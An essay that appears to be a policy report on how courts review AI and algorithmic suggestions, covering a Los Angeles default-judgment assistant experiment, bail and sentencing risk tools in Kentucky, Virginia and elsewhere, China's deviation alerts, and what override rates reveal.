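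McNall's sources were unusually easy to check because he used the tool on documents in the case. A party who doubted a summary could compare it with the originals. He did not use AI for legal research, so the tool could not invent or overlook a precedent. But his published account could have listed the documents he had summarised, so that a party could check whether the tool had left out, for example, a letter on which her argument depended.

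### Default judgments in Los Angeles

Neither judge's disclosure shows whether citations help people find mistakes. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, July 2026) provides the best evidence, from an experiment on debt cases from the Superior Court of Los Angeles. A default judgment is a ruling for the claimant because the defendant did not respond. Defendants respond in only 6% of the court's debt collection cases, so in most of them nobody on the other side checks the claimant's papers.

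The court's own staff manually review as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment in debt cases each year. The staff attorneys have to check more than a dozen legal requirements in each case. Worledge and colleagues estimate that the attorneys spend an average of four minutes per case.

#### The audit

The researchers first checked how well the court had performed without AI. They took 188 cases filed in 2023 and 2024 by debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts and try to collect them. The court had granted default judgment in all of them. Law students working as research assistants applied a detailed checklist to each case, taking 14 minutes on average. Three of them reviewed each case independently, and the researchers adopted the majority view on each requirement.

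The researchers found that 4% of the cases had major defects that should have prevented judgment, such as a claim filed after the legal time limit or missing essential evidence. In 10%, inconsistencies between the complaint and the later request for judgment should have reduced the award. In 32%, the claimant should have had to correct errors before getting judgment. They estimate that Los Angeles alone may issue more than a thousand erroneous default judgments in debt cases each year.

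About half the sample came from requests for default judgment, chosen without regard to the outcome. The court had rejected none of these requests for failing the requirements the researchers audited, although six had defects serious enough to prevent judgment. All 188 judgments had gone through the court's ordinary process, which involved no software.

#### The assistant

The researchers then worked with the court's judges and attorneys to build a "Default Assistant" that checks a case file against seven requirements. It converts the scanned pages to text and searches them, retrieving four or ten pages for each question. A language model, GPT-4.1, picks out the quotations and tables that bear on the question. A separate program looks for each one in the original file and discards any it can't find. The model then uses what remains to recommend "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and write a short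 explanation. Each citation links to the page it came from, usually with the passage highlighted.

The program checks the quotations before the model writes its explanation, so the reviewer should not receive invented quotations, the problem that misled the judge in Vijayawada. This check does not help if the system retrieves the wrong pages, but the researchers found that this rarely happened in the 20 cases they used for development.

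#### The experiment

The researchers recruited 66 law students and gave them 80 minutes of training, designed with a court attorney who specialises in these reviews. They randomly assigned the students to work with or without the assistant, in separate rooms. Both groups had the same files, the same checklist and up to ten minutes per case. Each student reviewed 12 cases, and the researchers compared 204 case reviews from each group.

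When a student ran out of time, the website automatically marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied. This would be dangerous in a real court, because the court would be recording approval of checks that nobody had made.

Students' accuracy on the average requirement rose by 5.3 percentage points with the assistant, a relative gain of 6.0%. They also worked 25.9% faster, saving about 13 seconds per requirement. Their confidence in their answers did not change significantly. An asterisk in the table marks a statistically significant difference between the two groups of students.

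| Requirement | Students alone | Students with the assistant | Assistant alone | Time saved by students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and claim within the time limit | 78% | 88%* | 87% | 34%* |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95%* | 94% | 30%* |
| Debtor's last known address | 85% | 92%* | 89% | 31%* |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 93% | 92% | 18% |
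| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% | 7% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 98% | 30%* |
| Request consistent with the complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% | 24%* |

The clearest gains came on questions that require searching many pages for a particular fact. Students with the assistant made 62% fewer errors about the written-off balance, 48% fewer about the address, and 47% fewer about the last payment and time limit. A citation suits this work because it takes the reviewer straight to the page where the fact should be.

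#### Where citations did not help

On the other four requirements, the gain in accuracy was not statistically significant. Two of them, the sworn declaration and the evidence of agreement, left little room for improvement because students working alone were already right about them at least 95% of the time. None of the cases had a defect on either point.

When checking whether requests were consistent, students with the assistant caught about 17 of the 18 defects, compared with 11 for those without it. But they also wrongly rejected slightly more sound requests, so their overall accuracy barely changed. A debtor facing an inflated judgment would care much more about the missed defects than about overall accuracy.

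The result for chain of ownership is the most worrying. A debt buyer must prove every sale of the debt from the original lender down to itself, and both groups caught only half of the six defects. Six is too few to prove anything, but the result is what one would expect if citations are less useful when the problem is a missing document. The assistant can highlight the sales in the file, but the reviewer has to notice that one is absent.

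#### How much the human review added

The table also gives a rough measure of what the students themselves contributed. Averaged over the seven requirements, students working alone were right 88.4% of the time, the assistant alone 92.7%, and students with the assistant 93.7%. Students who accepted every recommendation without reading anything would therefore have achieved about 4.3 points of the 5.3-point gain. Worledge and colleagues did not find the small advantage of assisted students over the assistant alone statistically significant.

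The students corrected most of the assistant's mistakes, so they weren't merely clicking "accept", but they did accept some errors that unaided students avoided. The experiment can't show that the citations were responsible for the corrections, because students saw the recommendations and citations together and no other group received recommendations without citations. The paper also doesn't report how often students opened the links.

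Court staff might do better or worse than the students. They have more experience but much less time per case, and they would use the tool for months instead of one session. The researchers warn that people may come to rely on it too much over time, and they are planning a year-long study with the court.

### Do citations make the review real?

The argument for citations is that they make checking faster. A clerk who doubts a date can turn to the cited page instead of searching the whole file, which averages 55 pages in the Los Angeles sample. Someone with four minutes per case is more likely to make a check that takes ten seconds than one that takes five minutes. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research in which evidence that people could check reduced their over-reliance on AI, while free-form explanations increased it.

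But people may skip a check even when it is easy. A clerk can open all five judgments cited in a draft, close them within twenty seconds and still leave a complete list of opened sources.

A short note is better evidence that the clerk read an authority. For each authority that matters to the outcome, she could record the paragraph she relied on and what it supports, such as "paragraph 14, contract rate applies after default". This would be harder to write without reading the judgment, and anyone with a copy could check it in a minute. She could ask a chatbot to write the note, but she would then be putting her name to a specific claim that might be false.

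#### Real sources that do not support the draft

A working link proves only that a document exists. In a separate Quebec case, a court annulled an arbitrator's award that had relied exclusively on authorities either invented by AI or irrelevant, according to Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration*. Looking up the citations would have exposed the invented authorities, but somebody had to read the others to see that they were irrelevant.

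Lawyers' filings contain a subtler version of the problem. *Judge slams Ontario lawyer for filing made-up legal quotes* (Humphreys, 2026) describes a lawyer who gave a court seven fake quotations from real cases. He blamed human error and denied that AI was responsible. Links to those cases would have worked, and a reviewer who checked only the case names would have found nothing wrong.

Software can catch false quotations by searching for the exact words, as the Default Assistant does. It has more difficulty catching a real quotation that the draft misuses. Judgments often set out the losing side's argument before rejecting it, so a draft can quote a real sentence from the right paragraph and present it as the law when the court held the opposite. This is why Peralta's standard for validation includes a check that the law fits the case, separate from the check of the sources.

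#### What the draft left out

Omissions are the hardest problem, because the reviewer can check every citation properly and still approve a bad draft. One of the assistant's recommendations cites page 2 of a complaint for a last payment on 4 December 2022. Suppose an account statement on page 41 of the same file showed that the last payment was in 2018, which would put the claim outside California's four-year limit. If the tool retrieved only four pages, not including page 41, the reviewer would see a genuine quotation, a working link and a highlighted date, and could wrongly conclude that the claim was in time.

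A complete list of retrieved pages would let the debtor's lawyer see later that the tool had passed over page 41. Keeping the passages that scored just below the cut-off would be even more useful, because they are likely to include any good source that narrowly missed selection. But most debtors in these cases never respond to the claim, let alone hire a lawyer to examine the search results, so the only check that helps them is one the court makes before judgment.

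That check has to start from the file or the law rather than the draft. If the file is short, the clerk can read the payment records before the recommendation. For legal research, she can run her own search in a separate database, preferably before seeing the tool's list of cases, which may influence what she looks for. This uses some of the time the software saved, so a court may want to reserve it for points that could change the outcome.

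The reviewer's search terms and results should go in the record beside the tool's sources. If the leading case on interest appears in her results but not in the draft, she can correct the omission. If it appears in neither, a later reader can at least see her search terms and try others.

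## Whether the judge was free to disagree

A clerk may find the leading case that the software missed, and the judge may still sign the draft because correcting it would take an hour she doesn't have. Her freedom to disagree with an algorithmic suggestion has three levels:

- Legal power means that the law lets her decide against the suggestion.
- A working control means that the software lets her reject or rewrite it and carry on with the case.
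- Practical freedom means that she has the time and knowledge to disagree, and that nobody will penalise her for it.

Courts rarely dispute that judges have the legal power to disagree with an algorithm's suggestion. Brazil's resolution and the EU's AI Act guarantee this power, and senior Chinese judges endorse it. Liu Guixiang of China's Supreme People's Court stressed in September 2025 that final decisions must rest with humans (Yoo, 2025, *Chinese Supreme Court judge says AI efficient in assisting courts*). In March 2026, the court's president, Zhang Jun, similarly warned about relying on algorithms (Caixin, 2026, *Two Sessions*). To document this power, a review record only needs to include the rule in force on the day of the review.

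An auditor can look at the screen to test whether a judge has a working control for disagreeing with a suggestion. Virginia's sentencing software, SWIFT, calculates a recommended sentencing range and a modified range that the judge may use for certain listed reasons, such as a defendant's substantial assistance. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission (2021) explains that the judge only has to tick a box to use the modified range, and needs no further explanation if the sentence falls within it. The control works and leaves a record, but a judge whose reason isn't listed has to depart from the range and explain why in writing.

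Practical freedom is the hardest level to see from outside. *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* (Zheng, 2026) reports that judges in Shenzhen handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025 with the help of an AI system, 249 more than the year before. The 2025 average is about three cases per working day. This figure doesn't show whether the software saves judges typing, which may leave them as much time to think as before, or whether they keep up by reading less. A judge who reads less to keep up has lost some of her freedom to disagree, even though her powers and the buttons on her screen are the same. Records of when she opened the file, received the suggestion and decided the case would help to tell which explanation is right.

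Penalties can be informal. For example, ICE supervisors overruled more of their officers' decisions to release detainees after the 2017 change to the tool.

### Rejecting, editing, ignoring and never asking

A judge who does not adopt a suggestion may have rejected, edited or ignored it, or may never have asked for one. The table shows these four cases for the unpaid-debt claim, in a court where software can draft an order that adds 1,200 in interest.

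| Response | What the judge does | What the court should record |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting | Reads the draft, disagrees and writes her own order | The unedited draft, her order, and the fact that she opened the draft first |
| Editing | Keeps the draft but cuts the interest to 800 | Both texts, with changes of substance marked separately from changes of wording |
| Ignoring | Leaves the draft unopened and writes her own order | The draft, marked "not opened", with no validator |
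| Never requesting | Writes her own order without asking for a draft | "No suggestion requested", and whether she could have requested one |

The saved texts will show whether a judge rejected or edited a suggestion, but a judge who ignored it can appear to have agreed. If a bail judge releases a defendant based on the file without looking at the risk score, and the score happens to be low, the data will look as if the judge followed the tool. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising research on judges' resistance to risk tools, notes that judges differ widely in how closely they follow algorithmic recommendations. Some of the judges who appear to follow them may not be reading them. A system log helps distinguish the two only if the judge has to open the suggestion to see it.

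Many systems create an entry only when the software produces a suggestion, so they have no record of cases in which the judge never requested one. A court that wants to know whether judges avoid its tool in difficult cases needs an entry for every case, including those without a suggestion. Some judges cannot choose whether to receive one. In Virginia, courts must have guidelines worksheets before them in every felony case outside the most serious class.

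Kentucky's bail data lack this entry. Until June 2011, judges could choose whether to hear a defendant's risk level before setting bail, and the data do not show which judges heard it. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) therefore had to infer from patterns in the decisions that judges had used the risk level in about 80% of cases.

### Reasons only for departing

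Some courts require a judge to give reasons for departing from a suggestion but not for following it. In New Jersey, a statewide pretrial programme assesses defendants' risk and recommends how to release them. If a judge departs from the recommendation in an order on release or its conditions, the New Jersey Revised Statutes (2021) require the judge to explain why in the document that authorises the release. The rule dates from 2014, and its wording had not changed by 2025.

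A good explanation for departing from a score identifies something the score leaves out. In State v. C.W., a 2017 appeal, Judge Sabatino, who wrote the opinion, had to consider how much a defendant's juvenile record should matter, since New Jersey's scores do not count it. A judge who departs from the score for that reason can say so in one sentence, and anyone with the file can check it.

Virginia applies a similar rule to sentencing. Under the Code of Virginia's *Use of discretionary sentencing guidelines*, as it stood in August 2026, the judge must state for the record that she has reviewed and considered the guidelines. If her sentence is above or below the recommended range, she must also file a written explanation. Readers therefore have an explanation to assess when the judge disagrees with the guidelines, but only an entry much like "AI used, output reviewed" when she agrees.

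The clerk sends the worksheets and any explanation to the state's sentencing commission within five days of the final order. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) analyzes in detail how far judges complied with the guidelines. The report's addressees include the General Assembly, which elects Virginia's judges, so a judge may care how her departures look.

A defendant, however, cannot appeal on the grounds that the explanation is missing or poor. The Virginia Public Access Project describes a bill, SB939, that would have required an adequate explanation and allowed appeals when a judge failed to give one. The bar on these appeals is still in the code.

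In Kentucky, by contrast, judges were to consider the risk assessment and, by default, release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money up front, under the Kentucky Revised Statutes as they stood in June 2026. The section does not require a judge who sets money bail for a low-risk defendant to explain why in writing. The duty to give written reasons arises later, when a judge refuses to release someone under a scheme that gives most jailed defendants a credit of $100 a day towards their bail.

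The Kentucky General Assembly's bill *An Act relating to pretrial release* (2026) proposed a better trigger, which would require written findings and reasons whenever a judge orders detention after a hearing. The judge would have to explain a decision to detain a high-risk defendant, in line with the score, as fully as a decision to detain a low-risk defendant against it.

### China's deviation alerts

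*Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (Luo, 2026) draws on fieldwork and documents to describe "case deviation alerts" in Chinese courts. These alerts appear when a draft judgment differs from earlier rulings or administrative guidelines, and some platforms also propose a correction. The judge may keep her draft, but she must first justify the deviation to the court's leaders.

Whether the software flags a judgment depends largely on which cases it treats as similar, and Luo reports that internal court authorities often decide this. If the software compares the debt claim with four routine loan disputes, it may flag a sound judgment for a borrower whose lender deceived him. Judges must also search for similar cases before they rule, so the choice of cases can influence the draft before any alert appears.

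Judges may also worry about who will read their explanations. *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice* (Papagianneas, 2023) explains that court leaders are Party members with political responsibilities, and that they used to supervise judges mainly by approving cases through a chain of superiors. The new software helps them identify cases for intervention more systematically. One provincial high court described the change as a move from "person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person".

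Neither work measures how strongly the alerts affect judges. Papagianneas relies largely on official reports about model projects and does not examine how judges use the systems. Luo does not report how many alerts judges receive or how often they keep their drafts.

Courts could probably find out whether judges were free to disagree with an alert. The alert appears after the judge has written a draft, so a system that saved the draft, the alert and the final judgment would show every change made after an alert. Similar records would not show the effect of a bail score, because the judge usually hears the score before deciding. But judges may learn what triggers an alert and write drafts that avoid it. Their files would then contain no alerts, and an auditor could mistake their caution for independent agreement.

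### Should a judge have to explain a departure?

The main argument for the duty is consistency. If two defendants have the same record and a judge departs from the recommendation for only one, she should be able to say what is different about him. Departures can also introduce prejudice. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary mentions a Kentucky bail tool that increased racial disparities in pretrial release. If judges overrode the tool more readily for some defendants than for others, written reasons would help expose the pattern.

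Reasons also make review easier. An appeal court can check whether a juvenile record exists, and a court that collects such reasons can learn what its tool leaves out. When a legislature has chosen the recommendation, as in Kentucky, a judge who departs from it is also departing from public policy, and it seems fair to ask why. The duty to give reasons adds little work, because a judge who agrees with nine suggestions out of ten has to explain only one decision in ten.

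The objection to requiring judges to justify departures from a suggestion is that it makes agreeing easier than disagreeing. A judge with mild doubts can avoid extra work by accepting the suggestion, a motive unrelated to the merits of the case. The duty also produces reasons in the wrong cases, because a judge who accepts a bad suggestion through automation bias writes nothing. CEPEJ's guidelines oppose any such duty.

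The strength of this objection depends on how much the judge has to write. According to Albright, after Kentucky's 2011 reform a judge could override the recommendation by saying a few words, such as "flight risk", to the pretrial officer on the phone. This would deter few judges, but a reviewer would learn very little from it. A reviewer would learn much more from a two-page memo to the court president, but having to write one would deter many more judges. The best compromise is probably to require a short reason that includes one fact the reviewer can check.

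### Two screens

Two courts might use the same bail software. In the first, a judge can accept a suggestion with one click, but she must type her reasons in a box to reject it. In the second, the box appears whether she accepts or rejects the suggestion.

Let *p* be the judge's estimate of the chance that the suggestion is wrong, *L* the cost she attaches to a wrong decision, and *c* the burden of filling in the box. On the first screen, accepting has an expected cost of *pL*, and rejecting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*L* + *c*. Rejecting is the better choice for her only if

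*p* > 1/2 + *c*/(2*L*).

If the box is a fifth as burdensome to her as a wrong decision, *c* is 0.2*L* and the threshold is 60%, so she will accept a suggestion she thinks has a 55% chance of being wrong. On the second screen, *c* appears on both sides and cancels out, so she rejects any suggestion she thinks is more likely wrong than right.

A fifth seems plausible even for a conscientious judge, because she has to fill in the box now, at the end of a long list of cases, and may never hear about the consequences of a wrong decision.

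The second court would also have better records, because an auditor could compare a judge's reasons for following one suggestion with her reasons for rejecting another. The first court would have no written reasons for the suggestions its judges accepted.

The second screen takes much more time, however. If a judge has 60 cases a day, rejects six suggestions and spends two minutes on each box, the first screen takes her 12 minutes and the second takes two hours. She would probably start pasting in "I agree with the assessment". The court could instead have the software pick a random tenth of cases and ask for reasons in those, whatever the judge's answer. This would take about 12 minutes a day, and neither answer would be quicker to give on average.

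Another option is to require reasons for the more serious outcome, as Kentucky's bill would for detention. Release then takes less work than detention, but a legislature can openly defend a preference for liberty more easily than a preference for whatever the software suggests.

### Blame and Kentucky's bail reform

Even if agreeing and disagreeing take the same effort, a judge may expect more blame for a mistake made against the software's advice. Albright looked for this effect in Kentucky, which introduced recommendations without changing how it calculated risk.

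From March 2011 to June 2013, pretrial officers scored defendants on a fixed list of twelve yes-or-no questions and classed them by total points as low risk (0 to 5), moderate risk (6 to 13) or high risk (14 to 24). An officer then phoned a judge, who set bail within a few minutes. The judge could hear the risk level but not the points behind it, which made the label hard to question.

On 8 June 2011, a new law began recommending release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, with no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Judges could already hear the risk level, so the recommendation should have had little effect if it only gave them information about risk. If it also made a lenient mistake less damaging to the judge, lenient decisions should have increased for low- and moderate-risk defendants only.

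Albright's data cover about 131,000 cases. Before the law, judges released 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Afterwards that share rose by about 15 percentage points relative to the high-risk group, an increase of roughly half.

#### Isolating the recommendation

To separate the recommendation's effect from other influences, Albright compared defendants just below and just above the line between moderate and high risk. After the law, being just below the line raised the chance of release without money bail by 12.7 percentage points. Before the law, the label "moderate" and differences in defendants' criminal records had already produced a gap of 6.5 points. Subtracting that gap leaves 6.2 points as the estimated effect of the recommendation, an increase of about 40% over the 16% release rate for defendants just above the line.

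The law also made it compulsory to discuss the risk level, which complicates the estimate because some judges may have started hearing the level at the same time as the recommendation. Albright estimated how many by looking at the line between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation is the same on both sides. The label made a difference of 7.9 points there before the law and 9.9 points after it. Dividing 7.9 by 9.9 gives the 80% estimate of how often judges had already used the risk level. Allowing for the other 20% puts the effect of the recommendation between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or 30% to 40%.

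A simpler check supports the same conclusion. Some defendants faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors, so a judge hardly needed a score to see that they were low risk. Their rate of release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

#### Was it blame?

Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges from blame. If someone commits a crime after release, the judge can point out that she followed the legislature's advice. A judge who departs from a recommendation to detain risks more blame. In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime. Critics said, among other things, that the bail did not match the risk assessment.

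The study did not measure blame, though. Albright infers its role from a model in which judges care only about their reputations, and supports the inference with anecdotes like the one from Milwaukee. Judges may simply have obeyed a new law. They also had to start giving a reason for overriding when the recommendations were introduced, so some of the effect may come from agreement being slightly easier. The data cover less than three months before the reform, and they come from a state where judges set bail by phone without seeing the defendant.

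Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's broader review found that risk tools had at most modest effects, which is a reason for caution about other courts. But a recommendation can influence many decisions even when judges often reject it. After Kentucky's reform, around half of low- and moderate-risk defendants still did not get the release that the law recommended.

Elections provide further evidence that outside pressure matters. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, a 2024 paper on bail, found that just before an election, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their release decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and rates of pretrial misconduct changed little. The judges' legal power did not change during this time. If review records include the date, an auditor can look for this pattern, even though judges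 are unlikely to give the election as a reason.

### When the score is the decision

A reviewer's practical freedom to disagree can also determine whether an automated decision is lawful. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on them if it is based solely on automated processing. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, makes it much harder for organisations to avoid this rule by having a person make the final decision.

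A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. It gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". On those facts, the Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision, because the bank drew strongly on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ an explanation of the decision, because it had not made one, and the bank could not have explained the score, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

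This was the Court's first interpretation of Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog (2023). The ruling does not ban such scores outright. An automated decision can be lawful if it is necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards.

The SCHUFA case concerned private lending, and a separate EU directive covers personal data in criminal justice, so the ruling doesn't directly settle how judges may use risk scores. But its reasoning could plausibly extend to some civil cases. If a company scored debtors' ability to pay, and judges refused a payment plan to almost everyone with a low score, a debtor could argue that the company's software had in effect decided her case. The court could reply that the judge was free to disagree with the score, but the bank in SCHUFA could also have lent despite the score.

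#### The record as evidence

A review record could support either side in that dispute. The debtor would look for hundreds of cases in which judges refused a plan within seconds of a low score, and for signs that the judges didn't know what the score measured. The court would look for cases in which judges read the file first and granted a plan despite a low score.

A careful judge will often agree with an accurate score, so a high rate of agreement would not prove the debtor's case. The most useful cases are those where the file contains something important that the score ignores, such as a new job. If judges granted plans in a fair number of these cases, they were probably weighing the score against other evidence, but if they refused nearly all of them, they were probably just following the score. The debtor would need records from many cases to show this, but a detailed entry from her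 own case could show whether the judge considered her new job.

Such an entry could be brief. It might record that the judge opened the debtor's evidence at 10:05 and the score at 10:20, that the screen offered "grant" and "refuse" and had the same box for reasons under both, and that no superior had to approve either answer. It would also include her reason: "New job since March; score uses last year's income."

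The Court of Justice noted that whoever controls the processing of personal data must be able to demonstrate compliance with the regulation's basic principles, including lawfulness. A court that had kept only the scores and the signed orders could show that its judges had the power to disagree, but it would struggle to show that they had a realistic chance to use it.

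## What rates of agreement and disagreement show

A court that keeps both its software's suggestions and its judges' final decisions can calculate an override rate. This rate depends on how good the software is as well as how carefully people check it, so a very low rate does not prove that judges are rubber-stamping suggestions, nor does a high rate prove that they are exercising independent judgment.

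### One rate, two courts

Let *e* be the share of suggestions that are wrong, *d* the share of those that reviewers catch, and *f* the share of correct suggestions that reviewers override anyway. The override rate is

*ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*.

Suppose two courts each use software to draft 1,000 orders. In the first court, 100 drafts are wrong, and reviewers catch 20 of them and override 9 of the 900 correct drafts. In the second, 30 drafts are wrong, and reviewers catch 27 of them and override about 2 of the 970 correct drafts.

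| Per 1,000 drafts | First court | Second court |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 100 | 30 |
| Wrong drafts that reviewers override | 20 | 27 |
| Correct drafts that reviewers override | 9 | 2 |
| All overrides | 29 | 29 |
| Wrong drafts that take effect | 80 | 3 |

Both courts would report an override rate of 2.9%, but errors would remain in 8% of the first court's cases and 0.3% of the second's.

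A change in the rate is just as ambiguous. If the first court's rate falls to just under 2% the following year, the supplier may have halved the software's error rate, which would leave errors in 4% of cases after review. Or the reviewers may have grown tired and started catching half as many errors as before, which would leave errors in 9% of cases.

High override rates can also mislead. If overly suspicious reviewers in the first court caught 90% of wrong drafts but also overrode 20% of correct ones, the override rate would be 27%. They would miss 10 wrong drafts and replace 180 correct ones. Assuming that replacing a correct draft produces a wrong order, the court would issue 190 wrong orders, compared with 100 if the reviewers had approved every draft unread.

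On that assumption, overrides reduce errors only if *ed* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. When a tenth of the drafts are wrong, reviewers must override wrong drafts at more than nine times the rate at which they override correct ones. This gets harder as the software improves, and at an error rate of 1% the ratio must be more than 99 to 1.

The law often allows more than one acceptable answer. A judge who changes a suggested award from 5,000 to 5,500 may be replacing one reasonable figure with another. In such cases, an auditor can count the changes but can't sort them neatly into good and bad ones.

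### Agreement by coincidence

Judges can agree with a tool that has no influence on them. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. A risk tool gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the chance of missing court and one for the chance of a new arrest. It recommended detention for anyone who scored 6 for new arrest, about 16% of defendants, and release for everyone else.

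Judges overrode 18% of these recommendations, so they agreed with 82%. But the tool recommended release for 84% of defendants, and 83% were released before trial. If judges had ignored the tool and released 83% of defendants at random, they would still have agreed with it about 72% of the time (0.84 × 0.83 + 0.16 × 0.17). Judges who read the file but never saw the recommendation would agree with it more often than that, because they and the tool both use the criminal record.

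The tool had some influence in this city, though the 82% figure alone could not have shown it. Release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation switched from release to detention, a sharper drop than a gradual rise in risk would explain.

In some courts the tool may have almost no influence. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 criminal judges and other officials in Pennsylvania and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored a new risk tool for sentencing. An override rate from such a court would measure only how often the judge's own decision happened to differ from the tool's suggestion.

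The 18% also combines two very different rates. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. A court that published only the combined figure would hide that its judges rejected most recommendations to detain.

Staff may change the suggestion before the judge sees it. Riley, who interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work across eight US jurisdictions, notes that pretrial officers can override risk assessments too. In the city Angelova and colleagues studied, officers recommended departing from the tool in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favour of detention. A judge who then detains the defendant has overridden the tool but followed the officer. The record needs to include both recommendations, or an auditor may attribute the officer's judgment to the judge.

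### Virginia's two rates

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) examines a sentencing tool that Virginia introduced statewide in July 2002. The tool covered people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offenses who faced jail or prison under the state's sentencing guidelines and had no violent convictions. A ticked box on the worksheet recommended "diversion" (probation or another lighter punishment) for anyone who scored below a cut-off set to pick out the lowest-risk quarter.

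Judges followed 44% of the recommendations for diversion, while the state's sentencing commission reported that about 80% of felony sentences complied with the guidelines. Both figures can be right, partly because a recommendation for diversion only widened the range of sentences that counted as compliant. A judge who imposed the ordinary prison term instead had overridden the recommendation but still complied with the guidelines. An override rate therefore can't be interpreted unless the record shows what was suggested and what counts as departing from it.

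Only about 70% of the defendants who appeared eligible had a risk assessment on file, so some eligible cases had no suggestion to count, although the researchers' definition of eligibility was slightly too broad. Commission staff said an assessment was less likely when the prosecutor and defence had already agreed on a fixed sentence. In those cases the judge was approving a deal, so even where there was a score, the prosecutor may have been the one who rejected the suggestion.

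#### Influence despite frequent overrides

One recommendation affected sentences even though judges rejected it more often than they accepted it. Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants who scored just below the cut-off, and so got the recommendation, with otherwise very similar defendants who scored just above it. Those who got the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

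The tool did not reduce the overall incarceration rate, though. If some low-risk defendants got lighter sentences, others must have got heavier ones. Judges seem to have treated an empty box as advice to be strict, although the tool never gave such advice. An override rate misses this effect because it covers only cases where the tool made a suggestion.

Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders could only raise the top of the recommended range, by 50%, 100% or 300%. But after its introduction, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences fell by about 24%. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score protected judges from blame for leniency they would otherwise have feared to show. Albright infers a similar effect in Kentucky.

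#### Were the overrides mistakes?

Age was one of the most heavily weighted factors in the tool for nonviolent offenders. Being under 30 added 13 points to a person's score, while five or more previous adult incarcerations added nine. Judges often disagreed with the result and treated defendants under 23 leniently despite their high scores. After judges began using the tool, the chance of incarceration for this group rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, it rose by 15 percentage points.

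Many of these overrides were probably poor predictions, since young people do reoffend more. They may still have led to the right sentences, because courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter punishment. The share of wrong suggestions, *e*, therefore depends on whether the decision is meant to predict reoffending or to set a punishment.

Because judges had this discretion, the tool achieved little of what its designers wanted. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time. In the journal version of the study, published under the same title, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) likewise report no detectable gain in public safety and no detectable fall in incarceration. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the study's simulations suggest that if judges had always followed the recommendations for diversion, they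 would have imprisoned fewer people, but reoffending would have been slightly higher.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi take the declining use of Virginia's risk scores as evidence against automation bias in courts. That inference is reasonable for risk scores, which judges can disregard without effort, but weaker for draft rulings, because a judge who disagrees with a draft has to write a different ruling.

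### Overrides that made bail decisions worse

Overrides are easier to evaluate in bail than in sentencing because the law in the mid-Atlantic city gave judges the single aim of releasing most defendants while minimising "misconduct", meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. Angelova and colleagues could therefore test whether overrides helped judges meet that aim.

The researchers compared each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had instead released the 80 with the lowest scores. A judge who overrides the tool only because she is more lenient will match it on this test, since she can do better or worse only by ranking defendants differently than the tool does.

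Nobody can observe how a detained person would have behaved if released. The city assigned judges to cases almost at random within each shift, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. For each range of scores, the researchers compared misconduct across judges with different release rates, then extended the pattern to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if everyone in that range had been released.

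An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the tool. On average, overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Around 69% of judges did worse than they would have by choosing whom to release at random, though the margin of error is wide. The misconduct rate was 15.9% among released defendants, compared with an estimated 14.7% if every defendant had been released. If that estimate is right, the detained defendants were on average less likely to commit misconduct on release than those the judges let go.

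#### The judges who beat the tool

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the tool, but they overrode it about as often as the other judges did, at similar scores and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. A court administrator could not have used override rates to tell which judges' overrides to trust.

The difference seems to come from what the judges knew beyond the tool's data and how they used it. The researchers built a second algorithm that imitated each group's release decisions using only the recorded factors. The stronger judges did better than their imitation, which suggests that they drew on something useful outside the data. The weaker judges did worse than theirs, so the extra information apparently made their decisions worse.

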